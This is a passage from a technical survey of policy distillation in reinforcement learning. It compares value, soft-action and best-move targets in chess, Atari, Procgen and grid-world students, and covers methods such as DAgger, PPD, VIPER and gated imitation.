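| Best move | 100,000 | 6.6 million | 20.8% | 36.6% |

With 100,000 games, the position-value student did worse than the best-move student on both measures and was 389 Elo points weaker. Position values may therefore need tens of millions of positions to lead as they did in the larger study, although the two studies also trained their networks differently. The position-value student probably did worse because small errors in value can reverse the order of two good actions, which is the reason Rusu and colleagues gave for the weak results of squared error on Atari. A best-move label trains the choice directly,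 so it can be more useful when data are scarce.

The table also helps separate the effect of more positions from the effect of more labels per position. The best-move student trained on 100,000 games beat the move-value student trained on 10,000, despite having fewer than half as many examples. Having ten times as many positions helped more than having the values of all the rejected moves.

Ye and colleagues also trained a diffusion model on a richer target: the best move, the next three positions, and the best move in each. A diffusion model fills in such a sequence over several rounds of correction. Trained on 10,000 games, it chose Stockfish's move 41.3% of the time, more often than the move-value student trained on 100,000. It still reached 39.5% when they replaced the later best moves with random moves and used the positions those led to. Most of the gain therefore came from learning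 how moves change the board rather than from learning more about which moves Stockfish chooses. The gain also depended on the type of model, since an ordinary transformer trained on the same sequences reached only 27.4%.

### Squared error and classification

The chess students usually predicted values by classification rather than by minimising squared error. Ruoss and colleagues divided the range from 0% to 100% into bins and trained the student to predict which bin a value falls into. The student's estimate is the probability-weighted average over all bins. With 128 bins, as in their largest networks, each bin is about 0.8 percentage points wide. A one-hot target for a value of 60% puts all the probability on the bin from 59.4% to 60.2%. A smoothed target, known as HL-Gauss, spreads the probability in a bell curve, with about 46% on that bin, 34% on the one above and 13% on the one below.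 Smoothing preserves small differences in value, because moves worth 59.5% and 60.1% have the same one-hot target but different smoothed targets.

Ruoss and colleagues compared the three losses for move values with the 9-million-parameter network:

| Loss | Puzzles solved | Stockfish's best move chosen | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed bins | 82.0% | 61.8% | 0.257 |
| One-hot bins | 80.6% | 61.9% | 0.257 |
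| Squared error | 80.8% | 58.9% | 0.240 |

The test used only 1,000 puzzles, so the differences in puzzle accuracy could be due to chance. Squared error was about three points worse than classification at finding the best move, but the squared-error student still solved 15 percentage points more puzzles than the best-move student. Even without classification, value targets would therefore have beaten best moves on the million games.

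In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) compared one-hot and smoothed bins on the same chess task, using networks of up to 270 million parameters. Smoothed bins did better, and the largest network almost matched AlphaZero's puzzle score with 400 search simulations per move. They report a 70% improvement in the performance gap to Stockfish. A summary chart groups this figure with gains over squared error, but the chess gain was over one-hot bins. They left squared error out of the chess comparison because Ruoss and colleagues had already found it worse than one-hot bins.

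Farebrother and colleagues' evidence on squared error comes mainly from agents that learn from rewards. Across 60 Atari games, a DQN trained with smoothed bins clearly outperformed one trained with squared error. Using bins but minimising squared error brought no gain, so the loss itself mattered. In these games, the simulator repeated the agent's previous action 25% of the time instead of carrying out the new one. When they removed this randomness, smoothed bins and squared error performed about equally well. They conclude that classification helps partly because it copes better with noisy targets, and partly because it copes better with targets that change during training.

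Neither problem should be severe in distillation from a frozen DQN, which always gives the same Q-values for the same input. Classification might therefore have helped Rusu and colleagues' students less than it helps agents that learn from rewards. To test this directly, one could convert the teacher's Q-values into smoothed bins and repeat their comparison.

### A bounded scale and larger gaps

The amount of data doesn't fully explain the different outcomes either. At 15 choices per second, the 500 hours of Atari play contained about 27 million states, which is the same order of magnitude as the 40 million examples in the chess comparison. In chess, move values beat best moves as targets even with only 10,000 games. Successive Atari screens are very similar, though, so 27 million of them contain less variety than the same number of chess positions.

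A more likely explanation is that values in chess are easier to learn and differ more between moves. Every value lies between 0% and 100%, which avoids one of the problems Rusu and colleagues had expected, Q-values with no upper limit. Converting centipawns to win probabilities also makes differences larger when the game is close. An extra pawn raises the chance of winning from 50% to 59% in an even position, but by less than one percentage point for a player who is already ten pawns ahead. A single bad move can also lose a chess game, while an Atari agent can often recover from a bad choice. When values differ more between moves, errors in the student's estimates are less likely to change which move it ranks highest.

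On the bounded scale, Ruoss and colleagues gave every position with a forced checkmate a value of 100%, so the labels don't favour a quick win over a slow one. In one game, their student could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a line that took five. In other winning positions, it switched between plans and sometimes failed to win at all. To address this, they let Stockfish choose the move when the top five moves all had values above 99%. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes favouring earlier wins by discounting the results of games that are far from over, but the benefit is still unclear.

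### The search's chosen move or its whole distribution

Move values, position values and best moves differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of more information per state. A smaller experiment with the board game Hex isolates that effect more cleanly. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) used Monte Carlo tree search as the teacher. This method simulates many games from the current position, tries promising moves more often, and then plays the move it has tried most.

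Let n(s,a) be the number of simulations that tried move a in position s, n(s) the total, which was 10,000, and a* the most-tried move. Anthony and colleagues trained two students on the same 100,000 positions with these losses:

Chosen move: −ln π(a*)

Search distribution: −Σₐ (n(s,a)/n(s)) ln π(a)

If the search tried one move 5,100 times and another 4,900 times, the chosen-move target gives the first move 100% and the second 0%, while the search distribution gives them 51% and 49%. Training on the search distribution therefore penalises a student less for confusing moves that the search rated about equally good.

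The two students predicted the search's move almost equally well, with error rates of 47.0% for the one trained on the chosen move and 47.7% for the one trained on the search distribution. But the student trained on the distribution was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 57% of games against the other. The positions and the number of examples were the same, so the gain came from the extra information per position. Both students always played the move they rated most likely in these games, so differences in randomness can't explain the gain.

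Anthony and colleagues then added 300,000 positions from the stronger student's own games to its training data, which raised its strength by another 120 points. This changed both the number and the kind of positions. This larger gain also took much more computation, because each new position required another 10,000 simulations, whereas the distribution is a by-product of a search that has to run anyway.

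In the full Expert Iteration algorithm, the student's probabilities guide the next round of searches, which produce new targets. The relative strength of rejected moves then matters, because a later search may find that one of them is better. But how often a search tries a move depends on its rule for exploring uncertain moves as well as on the move's value. The search distribution is therefore not a softmax of move values at a known temperature, and readers can't convert its percentages directly into differences in value.

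### Searchless chess up to 2026

Leela Chess Zero is a reinforcement-learning teacher that supplies both soft action targets and values. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), its network learns from self-play: one output is trained to match the search's distribution over moves, and another to predict the result of the game. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (September 2026) still uses this combination and divides the result into win, draw and loss.

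*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) adds another training target for Leela, the same move distribution at a temperature of 4. This changes probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% to about 53%, 30% and 17%, which gives the less-tried moves more influence on training. Hinton and colleagues used high temperatures for the same purpose. Leela's network learns from both the original and softened distributions, so it doesn't have to give up precision about the best moves.

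In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a 191-million-parameter network on recorded games between copies of Leela. The network can play the move to which it assigns the highest probability, or it can rate the position after every legal move and play the move with the best rating. They compared it with an older Leela network and the largest student of Ruoss and colleagues.

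| Network and method of play | Elo | Puzzles solved | Billions of operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, move distribution | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| Chessformer, position values | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 |
| Older Leela network, move distribution | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 |
| Older Leela network, position values | 2168 | 92.5% | 249 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' student, move values | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 |

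A student trained on soft action targets can beat the strongest student trained on move values with less than 2% of the computation. The teacher and the network design also differ, so this doesn't show that soft targets are better. The design alone can matter more than the target. For example, Chessformer beat the older Leela network by 278 points when both played from the move distribution.

Within each Leela network, choosing moves by position value worked better than choosing them from the move distribution, by 92 points in one network and 72 in the other. Ruoss and colleagues found leads of 126 points for another Leela network and 215 for AlphaZero. These leads are smaller than the roughly 250 points by which their student trained on best moves trailed, as expected if soft targets recover part of what hard targets lose. But here too, playing from values takes about 20 times the computation,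 so the remaining lead doesn't necessarily mean that values are better targets.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, trained the released Chessformer network further by self-play, without search. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and the best version gained about 17 Elo points. They argue that the move distribution from a search is an imperfect target for a player that can't search. The small gain suggests either that the network was missing little strength or that their short training run recovered only part of it.

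Ruoss and colleagues also found that puzzle scores can be misleading. A version trained only on puzzles solved 96.8% of them but was 258 Elo points weaker. The best-move student also came last in games, so their comparison doesn't rest on puzzles alone. Labels such as "grandmaster level" need similar caution, because their largest student was rated 2895 against people in fast online games but only 2299 against other programs.

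In 71% of the puzzles Chessformer failed to solve, the winning move was its second choice. A test that scores only the chosen move would not show this.

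## What does the student learn about states the teacher rarely visits?

Stockfish could evaluate any move in any chess position, but students of a reinforcement-learning agent often train only on states from the teacher's own play, and a good teacher avoids most of the mistakes it could make. Suppose a teacher has four actions and acts at random 5% of the time. It takes each wrong action 1.25% of the time, so it reaches a state that requires three specific wrong actions in a row about once in 500,000 attempts.

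A richer target doesn't supply the missing information. The Q-values at the fork don't show which cupboard holds the bronze coin. Even a perfectly competent observer can infer almost nothing about the reward in states that an optimal teacher never visits.

A student's behavior in a state without a target depends on the student's design. A student that stores separate numbers for each state keeps its initial numbers for states without targets. A neural network computes its outputs for all states from the same parameters, so training on states with targets also changes its behavior in states without them, which can make that behavior better or worse.

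### How small mistakes add up

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for every step along a narrow path, and a student trained on the teacher's states leaves the path by mistake once in 1,000 steps. The teacher never left the path, so the student has no targets for the ground beside it and, in the worst case, never gets back. In that case, the student loses an average of 4.9 points in a 100-step episode and 18.8 in a 200-step episode. Doubling the length almost quadruples the loss, an effect known as compounding error, because a longer episode offers more chances to leave the path and more points to miss afterwards. A student that could return to the path, losing 2 points per mistake, would lose an average of only 0.2 points in 100 steps and 0.4 in 200.

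Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011 called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The student acts, the teacher labels the states the student visits with the actions it would take there, and the student trains again on all the data collected so far. After a few rounds, the student has training targets for states it reaches when it departs from the teacher's usual path. *Proximal Policy Distillation* points out that this is always possible in distillation, because the experimenter can run the teacher on any state the student reaches.

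Parisotto and colleagues applied the same analysis to Actor-Mimic. Let T be the number of steps and ε the loss that the student reaches on states from its own play. Let u be the most that one deviation from the teacher's choice can cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The student's total reward then falls short of the teacher's by at most

uTε / ln 2

This bound grows linearly with the episode length T. If the states come only from the teacher's play, the shortfall can grow with T². Parisotto and colleagues also got their best experimental results when the student generated the states.

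The linear bound becomes quadratic again if one wrong step ends the game, because the student then loses all the points still to come and u grows with T. Labels for the student's own states therefore help only where the student can recover. The loss ε is a cross-entropy, which can't fall below the entropy of the teacher's targets. If the teacher gives two actions 51% and 49%, even a perfect copy has a loss of 0.69. The bound is then about uT, which is what a student would lose by making the worst possible mistake at every step. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for the flat targets that a temperature of 1 produces in some Atari games. The accompanying proof that training converges applies to linear students, not to deep networks.

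### Who should generate the states?

Czarnecki and colleagues measured how much the source of the training states matters in 1,000 random grid worlds of 20 by 20 squares. The agent starts in the centre and can move in four directions, but 10% of the time it moves in a random one. About a tenth of the squares are walls, and another tenth subtract 1 point. A few end the episode with a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. The teachers learned by Q-learning, and the students trained for 30,000 steps to match the teachers' action probabilities. The states came from the teacher's moves in one condition, the student's moves in another, and uniformly random moves in a third.

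Student-driven training needed about a third as many steps as teacher-driven training to reach the teacher's score. It also produced a closer match to the teacher in the states that the student reached and in those that a random agent reached. Teacher-driven training produced a closer match only in the states the teacher usually visits. Which student is the more faithful copy depends on the states used to compare them. The states a student reaches itself matter most if it will act on its own.

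Students trained on states visited by a random agent matched the teacher most closely across the whole grid, but they took about ten times as many steps to reach the teacher's score as students trained on states they visited themselves. A random agent spends most of its time on squares that hardly affect the score and seldom follows the teacher's route to the end. Czarnecki and colleagues note that this approach doesn't scale to larger problems. In an Atari game, an agent that moves at random may never get past the opening.

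Student-driven training falls between these extremes because the student's behavior changes as it learns. At first it moves almost at random and collects targets for many squares around the start. As it improves, it concentrates on the teacher's route. In theory, a student with separate parameters for each state eventually matches the teacher in every reachable state, since its softmax never gives any action a probability of exactly zero. But the better it copies a near-deterministic teacher, the less often it visits states off the teacher's route, so what it learns about them depends mostly on its early wandering.

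The advantage of student-driven training shrank as the teachers became more random, and it disappeared for teachers whose policies were closest to uniform. A teacher that often takes inferior actions visits more of the grid on its own. Czarnecki and colleagues varied the randomness by changing the softmax temperature, which changed the targets as well as the states the teacher visited. An experimenter could separate these two effects by having the teacher act at a high temperature and supply targets at a low one.

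Every student in this experiment was a table with separate numbers for each distinct observation, so what it learned on one square carried over only to squares that gave the same observation. The results therefore measure the effect of coverage almost in isolation. A neural network could do better or worse in the missing states, depending on how it generalises.

Student-driven training may also fail to converge if the student learns from rewards at the same time. The states then depend on the student's own policy, and Czarnecki and colleagues proved that the usual update is not the gradient of any loss. In their example, an agent first chooses one of two rooms and then goes left or right. The rooms look the same to the student, so it has to follow the same rule in both.

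| | Left | Right | Teacher's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | Costs 1 point | Costs 2 points | None |
| Room B | Costs nothing | Costs 3 points | Favours right, and outweighs the cost |

While the student mostly visits room B, it learns to go right. Going right is penalized less in room A, so the student moves there and learns to go left. Going left is penalized less in room B, so it moves back, and the cycle repeats forever. Czarnecki and colleagues removed this cycle by adding a reward equal to minus the imitation loss in the next state, which makes the student account for the disagreements with the teacher that its choices lead to.

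### Students and teachers on unseen levels

In practice, student-driven imitation and reward often work well together. Giacomo Spigler combined them in *Proximal Policy Distillation* (PPD) and compared the result with pure imitation, both teacher-driven and student-driven. The teachers were PPO agents for 11 Atari games, four simulated robots and four games from Procgen, a collection that generates new levels automatically. The students had about a quarter of the teacher's parameters, the same number, or three to seven times as many, and all trained for 2 million steps. PPD maximises

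L_PPO − λ KL(teacher ‖ student)

where L_PPO is the ordinary PPO objective, which rewards successful actions, and λ sets the weight of imitation. A further factor limits the size of each update.

Procgen is the best test of how students act in unfamiliar states. Teachers and students trained on the same 200 levels of each game. The table gives the students' scores relative to their teachers' on those levels and on new ones.

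| Student | Levels | Teacher-driven | Student-driven | PPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Training | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Smaller | Unseen | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Same size | Training | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Same size | Unseen | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1.03 |
| Larger | Training | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Larger | Unseen | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.04 |

The two pure imitation methods differ only in whether the teacher or the student acts during training. Student-driven training scored four to six points higher on unseen levels. In Atari games, it led by eight points with students smaller than the teacher, seven with students of the same size and two with larger ones. On the simulated robots, the two methods scored almost the same. These margins are modest compared with the threefold gain in speed in the grid worlds, though final scores and speed aren't directly comparable. The Atari and Procgen teachers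 also trained with an entropy bonus, so they probably acted randomly often enough to visit a wider range of states than a near-deterministic teacher would.

Every student did better relative to its teacher on unseen levels than on training levels, mostly because the teachers' average score fell from 7.07 on training levels to 5.07 on unseen ones. The students' scores generally fell too, but by less. A PPD student of the same size as its teacher scored roughly 6.2 on training levels and 5.2 on unseen ones.

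The figures of 1.03 and 1.04 aren't firm evidence that PPD students beat their teachers, because their 95% confidence intervals extend down to 0.97 and 0.98. Any advantage also can't be credited to imitation alone, because these students learned from reward as well. But larger networks trained with PPO on reward alone for the same 2 million steps reached only 0.71 of the teacher's score on unseen levels. PPD's lead over the pure imitation methods may come partly from reusing each batch of experience several times, whereas those methods used it once.

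### More varied states from the same levels

An experimenter can also widen the teacher's range of states directly. Max Weltevrede and colleagues examined this in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, beginning with a theorem about tasks with a symmetry. In their example, a robot arm must move its hand to a target. The shoulder can sit anywhere on a circle around the target, and the best way to move the joints is the same from every position. The student receives coordinates that change with the shoulder's position, so it has to learn from examples that this position doesn't affect the best movement.

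The theorem concerns an ensemble, a group of N networks that learn from the same data and whose outputs the experimenter averages. Under strong assumptions, including infinitely wide networks and a teacher that is optimal in the training tasks, the ensemble's shortfall from optimal play in unseen tasks is, with high probability, at most

C (κ c₁ + c₂/√N)

Here C, c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on the task and the networks. The number κ measures how far an unseen position can be from the nearest one in the training data. For rotations it equals 2 sin(δ/2), where δ is the largest possible angle to the nearest training position. More training positions reduce the first term, and more networks reduce the second. Lowering an upper bound doesn't guarantee a better score, so Weltevrede and colleagues also tested both predictions.

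Single networks of ordinary width were first trained to copy the exact joint movements of a hand-written teacher, which are hard action targets for continuous actions. The values of κ in the table follow from the formula.

| Shoulder positions in training | κ | Score in training positions | Score in unseen positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

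The students scored almost the same in the positions they had trained on, but in new positions the student trained on eight positions scored nearly three times as high as the one trained on two. A test on the teacher's usual states would not have shown this difference. With four training positions, averaging 10 networks raised the score in new positions from 0.78 to 0.86, and averaging 100 raised it to 0.98.

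In a harder version, the arm's starting pose also varied. The teacher was a soft actor-critic agent trained on the full range of shoulder positions and poses, including those in the test. Students that learned from four starting situations scored 1.20 in those situations but only 0.39 in unseen ones, so they did not learn most of the teacher's broader skill. Weltevrede and colleagues then added 12 more starting poses at the same four shoulder positions. The score in unseen situations rose to 0.48 when the added poses were rotated copies of the old ones and to 0.49 when they were random. Variety therefore seems to matter more than symmetry, although the added poses also gave these students more data.

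The third experiment used Four Rooms, where an agent has to find its way through doorways to a goal in a small grid. The doorways, starting point and goal change between layouts. The teacher trained with PPO on 200 layouts and scored 0.92 out of 1 on them and 0.74 on 200 new ones. To keep the amount of data constant, Weltevrede and colleagues built three datasets of 500,000 states each. The first came from the teacher's normal play. For the second, a separate agent explored for up to 50 steps at the start of each episode before the teacher took over. The third was half normal play and half states that the exploring agent visited by itself.

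Students that matched the teacher's action probabilities did significantly better on new layouts when trained on either of the more varied datasets than when trained on normal play alone. In every case, an ensemble of ten outperformed a single student. An ensemble that learned from the teacher's play after exploration also did significantly better than the teacher. Weltevrede and colleagues needed only about 12% more steps in the environment to collect that ensemble's data than the teacher's training had taken.

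### Does beating the teacher mean copying it less faithfully?

A student that outscores its teacher on new levels can still match it wherever the student had targets. The Four Rooms ensembles all scored 0.92 on the training layouts, the same as the teacher, regardless of which dataset they learned from. The theorem holds even if the teacher plays arbitrarily badly outside the training tasks, because the student never trains on the teacher's outputs there. The student's behaviour in unseen states comes from how its network generalises from the states it trained on.

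In two of the four Procgen games, the larger student-driven imitators scored higher than the teacher on unseen levels, though they matched it on training levels in only one. In Jumper, they scored 8.43 on training levels, against the teacher's 8.39, and 5.90 on unseen levels, against 5.34. In Ninja, they scored only 5.12 on training levels, against 6.38, but 4.58 on unseen levels, against 4.44. In Coinrun and Miner, they scored below the teacher on both. With only five teachers per game, small differences such as the one on Ninja's unseen levels may be due to chance.

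Students of a bad teacher clearly benefit from departing from its targets. Czarnecki and colleagues replaced the teacher's first choice with another action in a quarter of the states it visited. The students' scores rose as they came to resemble this teacher, then fell as they learned its errors exactly. Spigler damaged the Procgen teachers by adding noise to their parameters. On a scale where the damaged teachers scored 0.65 on unseen levels, larger students that only imitated them scored 0.63 or 0.64, so generalisation alone did not repair the damage. PPD students scored 0.71. In a test on four Atari games with undamaged teachers, PPD students learned faster when the imitation weight λ was high but finished with better scores when it was low, which left them freer to deviate from the teacher. The effect was fairly small.

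A student that scores higher than its teacher may be a worse copy of the teacher's preferences, depending on why the teacher failed. Suppose a Four Rooms teacher misses a doorway in a new layout because its network doesn't recognise the pattern of walls. A student that goes through the doorway acts differently but reaches the outcome the teacher was rewarded for. If the teacher instead avoided the doorway because its training reward had penalised doorways, the same student would have lost a preference. The student scores higher in both cases, so to tell them apart an experimenter would have to compare the teacher's and student's action probabilities in the same unseen states, then find out what the teacher does when the doorway is easier to recognise.

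### The digit that a student never saw

Soft targets can sometimes teach a student about inputs that are missing from its training data. In 2015, Hinton and colleagues trained a small network on a large network's soft targets for images of handwritten digits, but removed every image of a 3. The student still recognised about 87% of the 3s in the test. It missed most of the others because a constant in its output for "3" was too low, as it had trained on no 3s. When they raised this constant, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s. In a more extreme version, they trained a student only on 7s and 8s, and after a similar correction it misclassified 13.2% of all test digits.

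Some 8s and 2s look a little like a 3, so over many images the student learns from the soft targets which strokes make a 3 more likely. It could not have learned this from hard labels, because the label "3" would never have appeared.

A close counterpart at the fork would be a teacher that always goes left for the gold while the coin on the right varies in value from game to game. The hard target is always "left". The soft target gives "right" a higher probability when that coin is worth more, so a student could learn to go right if a coin more valuable than the gold appeared. The student would know this kind of state well but would never have seen the teacher go right in it.

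The analogy fails when the state itself is missing from the student's training data. Other digits contain parts of a 3, but nothing visible at the fork resembles the cupboards in the side room, and the soft target doesn't describe them. The large network had also trained on thousands of real 3s, whereas a reinforcement-learning teacher may have little experience of the actions it rejects. A wrong turn can lead the student through a series of unfamiliar states, while misreading a digit doesn't affect the next image. Hinton and colleagues also chose the size of the correction using test results that included 3s, and a student that has just entered an unfamiliar room has no comparable results to use.

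Hinton and colleagues' student learned about 3s from the resemblance between images. A student that starts from the same initial weights as its teacher can also pick up traits from seemingly unrelated data, through a different mechanism.

### Changing the target and the states together

Testing whether soft or Q-value targets help in unfamiliar states requires varying the kind of target and the range of states independently. Weltevrede and colleagues did this in part in their Four Rooms experiments. On the same three sets of states, they trained some students on the teacher's probabilities and others on the actions recorded in the data, but they did not include Q-value targets.

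The half-and-half dataset improved the students that learned from probabilities but made those that learned from recorded actions considerably worse. This contrast is weak evidence about how informative the two targets are, because in the exploring agent's half of the data, the probabilities still came from the teacher, while the recorded actions came from an agent that never earned any reward. A hard target that gave the teacher's first choice in those states might have helped just as much as the soft one.

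The other two datasets allow a fairer comparison, because the teacher took all the recorded actions. But each recorded action is still a random sample from the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher goes left 70% of the time and ahead 30%, two visits to the same state can produce contradictory labels, and a network that trains for long enough may memorise them. Weltevrede and colleagues found that students trained on recorded actions overfitted much sooner. Their best settings used one or two passes through the data, compared with 50 or 100 for students trained on probabilities. Part of the benefit of soft targets in this experiment may therefore come from avoiding sampling noise rather than from the information they carry about rejected actions. The teacher's most likely action would be a better hard target for this comparison, because it is the same on every visit.

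In the chess experiments of Ye and colleagues, giving the student ten times as many positions helped more than giving it the values of all the rejected moves. But the additional positions came from the same kind of games, so the comparison tested the amount of data more than its range.

A full comparison would take little compute in grid worlds. An experimenter could train student networks on the teacher's best action, its action probabilities at several temperatures, or its Q-values, and repeat each with states collected by the teacher, the student and an exploring agent. The experimenter would then measure agreement with the teacher separately on squares with and without training targets. If all the students agreed with the teacher equally well on squares without targets, the extra information in soft and Q-value targets would help only in the states it describes. If students trained on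 soft or Q-value targets agreed more on those squares, they would have learned something more general about how the teacher ranks actions.

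## How can a student use the teacher's value estimates without copying them?

A developer can use the teacher's value estimates to guide training without requiring the student to output them. The estimates can help determine which choices the student most needs to get right, when it should stop copying the teacher, or how much credit it deserves for progress. In several of these methods, the student also receives rewards from the game, so its final preferences may come from those rewards instead of from the teacher.

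### Counting mistakes by what they cost

In DAgger, the teacher labels states from the student's own play, and every disagreement with the teacher counts as equally bad. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) illustrates the danger with a car near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the teacher's action is always "straight ahead", which is very easy to imitate. A student that drives off the cliff at once can therefore agree with its teacher almost perfectly.

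In AggreVaTe, the student plays until a random moment and tries an action, and then the teacher takes over until the end. The total cost from that moment on becomes the label for the action. The student trains to choose actions with low costs, and the cycle repeats with states from its improved play. The teacher doesn't need to output any values, but it must be available to take over.

VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), takes the costs from the teacher's Q-values instead. The cost of choosing action a in state s is

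V(s) − Q(s,a)

This is the advantage with its sign reversed, so with exact Q-values the costs add up to the student's expected shortfall against the teacher.

How much worse each action is than the best one matters most when a student can't copy everything the teacher does. Suppose a student can't tell two rooms apart and has to follow the same rule in both. Room A, which comes up in 80% of games, has a coin worth 10 points on the left and one worth 9 on the right. Room B has nothing on the left and a coin worth 10 on the right. The teacher goes left in A and right in B.

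| Student's rule | Disagrees with the teacher | Average loss per game |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 20% of games | 0.2 × 10 = 2 points |
| Always right | 80% of games | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 points |

A student that minimises how often it disagrees with the teacher goes left. If it instead minimises the return lost through those disagreements, it goes right and makes its mistakes in room A, where they lose little return.

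Soft action targets don't automatically solve this problem, even though they contain the size of the gaps. At a temperature of 1, the best the student can do is average the two targets, which gives "left" a probability of 58%. Q-value targets do solve it here, because the average Q-values are 8 for "left" and 9.2 for "right", so a student trained with squared error chooses "right". One way Ross and Bagnell suggest training the student is to have it predict the costs with squared error and choose the action with the lowest prediction, which brings back the difficulties of copying Q-values.

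Cost weighting can also change which outcome the student reaches. In an example from Bastani and colleagues, the teacher walks left along a corridor and goes down just before the end to collect a prize. A slightly smaller prize lies at the right-hand end. Suppose the prizes are worth 30 and 29.5 points, and the student can only go left all the time or right all the time. A student that always goes left makes one mistake, where it should go down, and earns nothing. A student that always goes right disagrees with the teacher at almost every step but loses only half a point. Cost weighting favours the student that goes right, which keeps the teacher's strong preference for a prize over nothing but loses its weak preference between the prizes.

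### What the weights achieved

VIPER's students are decision trees, which are easier to check than neural networks. Standard tree-learning algorithms can't use a separate penalty for each action, so VIPER samples each state for training in proportion to V(s) minus the lowest Q-value in that state. In Atari Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as input, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree of 769 nodes to match the DQN teacher's perfect score of 21 using this sampling, and one of 7,967 nodes when every mistake counted equally. For a score of 20, the trees had 127 and 3,459 nodes, respectively.

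A student can score perfectly in tests and still fail where its teacher doesn't. In a simplified version of Pong, a tree with 31 nodes never lost in 50 test games. But Bastani and colleagues used an automatic proof tool to find a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position. They traced the problem to a region where the tree's action was clearly wrong, and corrected it by hand.

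VIPER's weights are also cruder than the costs, because VIPER weights every mistake in a state equally. With Q-values of 1.00, 0.98 and 0.20, the weight is 0.80 even if the student chooses the second action, which has a cost of only 0.02. Both the weights and the costs depend only on differences between Q-values in the same state, so they contain no more information about the teacher's reward than soft targets at a known temperature do, and they leave the same potential shaping undetermined.

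A policy-gradient teacher has no Q-values, so Bastani and colleagues used its log-probabilities instead. This is sound only if the teacher's log-probabilities reflect its advantages, which they often don't without an entropy bonus. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) describes another substitute for Q-values with PPO teachers: the gap between the two highest logits. This gap can be small even where a third action would be disastrous. In tests reported in *DiPRL* (2026), VIPER trees matched a PPO teacher at balancing a pole but scored 0.55 to the teacher's 0.97 in DoorKey, a grid world where the agent has to find a key. Poor weights may be part of the reason, though a small tree may also be unable to represent the teacher's policy.

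In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) trained a student to copy a soft actor-critic teacher that adjusts an offshore wind farm's output to the needs of the grid. The student is a sum of simple curves that an expert can inspect. They weighted its squared error more heavily at moments when the teacher earned more than a simple price rule would have. The weighted and unweighted students matched the teacher's actions equally well on average, but the weighted one incurred costs of €0.58 per megawatt and settlement period, almost 8% less than the other's €0.63. An unweighted student with more curves reached €0.36, so adding capacity helped far more than weighting. The weights also emphasize profitable moments, which are not necessarily the ones where a mistake would be expensive.

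*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) uses the teacher's critic to decide where a simple student needs more capacity. The student is a set of linear controllers for different regions, and the algorithm adds new ones where the critic gives the student's actions the lowest values. But a low value may mean only that the situation is bad whatever the agent does. Subtracting the value of the student's action from the value of the teacher's action, as VIPER's loss does, would avoid this confusion.

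### Costs for the teacher and costs for the student

The teacher's Q-values estimate how well things will go if the teacher chooses every later action. Ross and Bagnell show how this can mislead a weaker student. In their example, a teacher can reach its goal by a short, narrow road between cliffs or by a longer, safe one, and it takes the short road. No policy available to the student can drive the narrow road without falling off, but some could manage the safe one. Their algorithm, AggreVaTe, still steers the student towards the narrow road, because it judges each action by how well the teacher would do afterwards.

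Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *When to Follow the Teacher*, avoid this by using the student's own advantages. Their method for language models maximises

Σₐ π_T(a|s) A_S(s,a) ln π_S(a|s)

averaged over states from the student's play. Here π_T and π_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and A_S(s,a) is the gain or loss in expected reward if the student takes action a and then continues by itself. Turning onto the narrow road would have a negative advantage for a student that falls off it, so training would make that turn less likely even though the teacher recommends it. The method estimates the advantages from the final rewards of the student's own answers. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, a student with 1.7 billion parameters scored 2.4 and 3.3 percentage points higher than with the other methods tested, which included plain copying and learning from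 reward.

In VIPER, any preferences the student acquires come from the teacher's Q-values, since the student receives no reward. In AggreVaTe, they come from the experimenter's measure of cost, combined with how the teacher would continue. In Sabbaghi and colleagues' method, the teacher affects how much weight each action gets, but the reward determines whether the student learns to choose or avoid it. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026) weights a teacher's actions by advantages estimated from the student's rewards, and describes these weights as unreliable until the student has had some success.

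### Copying only a better teacher

Czarnecki and colleagues used values to switch imitation on and off. Their student copies the teacher only in states from which the teacher would earn more than the student:

loss(s) = −Σₐ π_T(a|s) ln π_S(a|s) if V_T(s) > V_S(s), and 0 otherwise

V_T and V_S are the state values for the teacher's play and the student's play. Suppose a teacher at the fork always takes the silver coin, worth 8 points. A student that can expect only 5 points from its own play copies the teacher. Once the student's own play is worth 8, the gate turns off the imitation loss, and the game's rewards can then lead the student to the gold coin, worth 9. Without the gate, the imitation loss would keep pulling the student back to the silver coin. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that a student that fully satisfies the gated loss does at least as well as its teacher.

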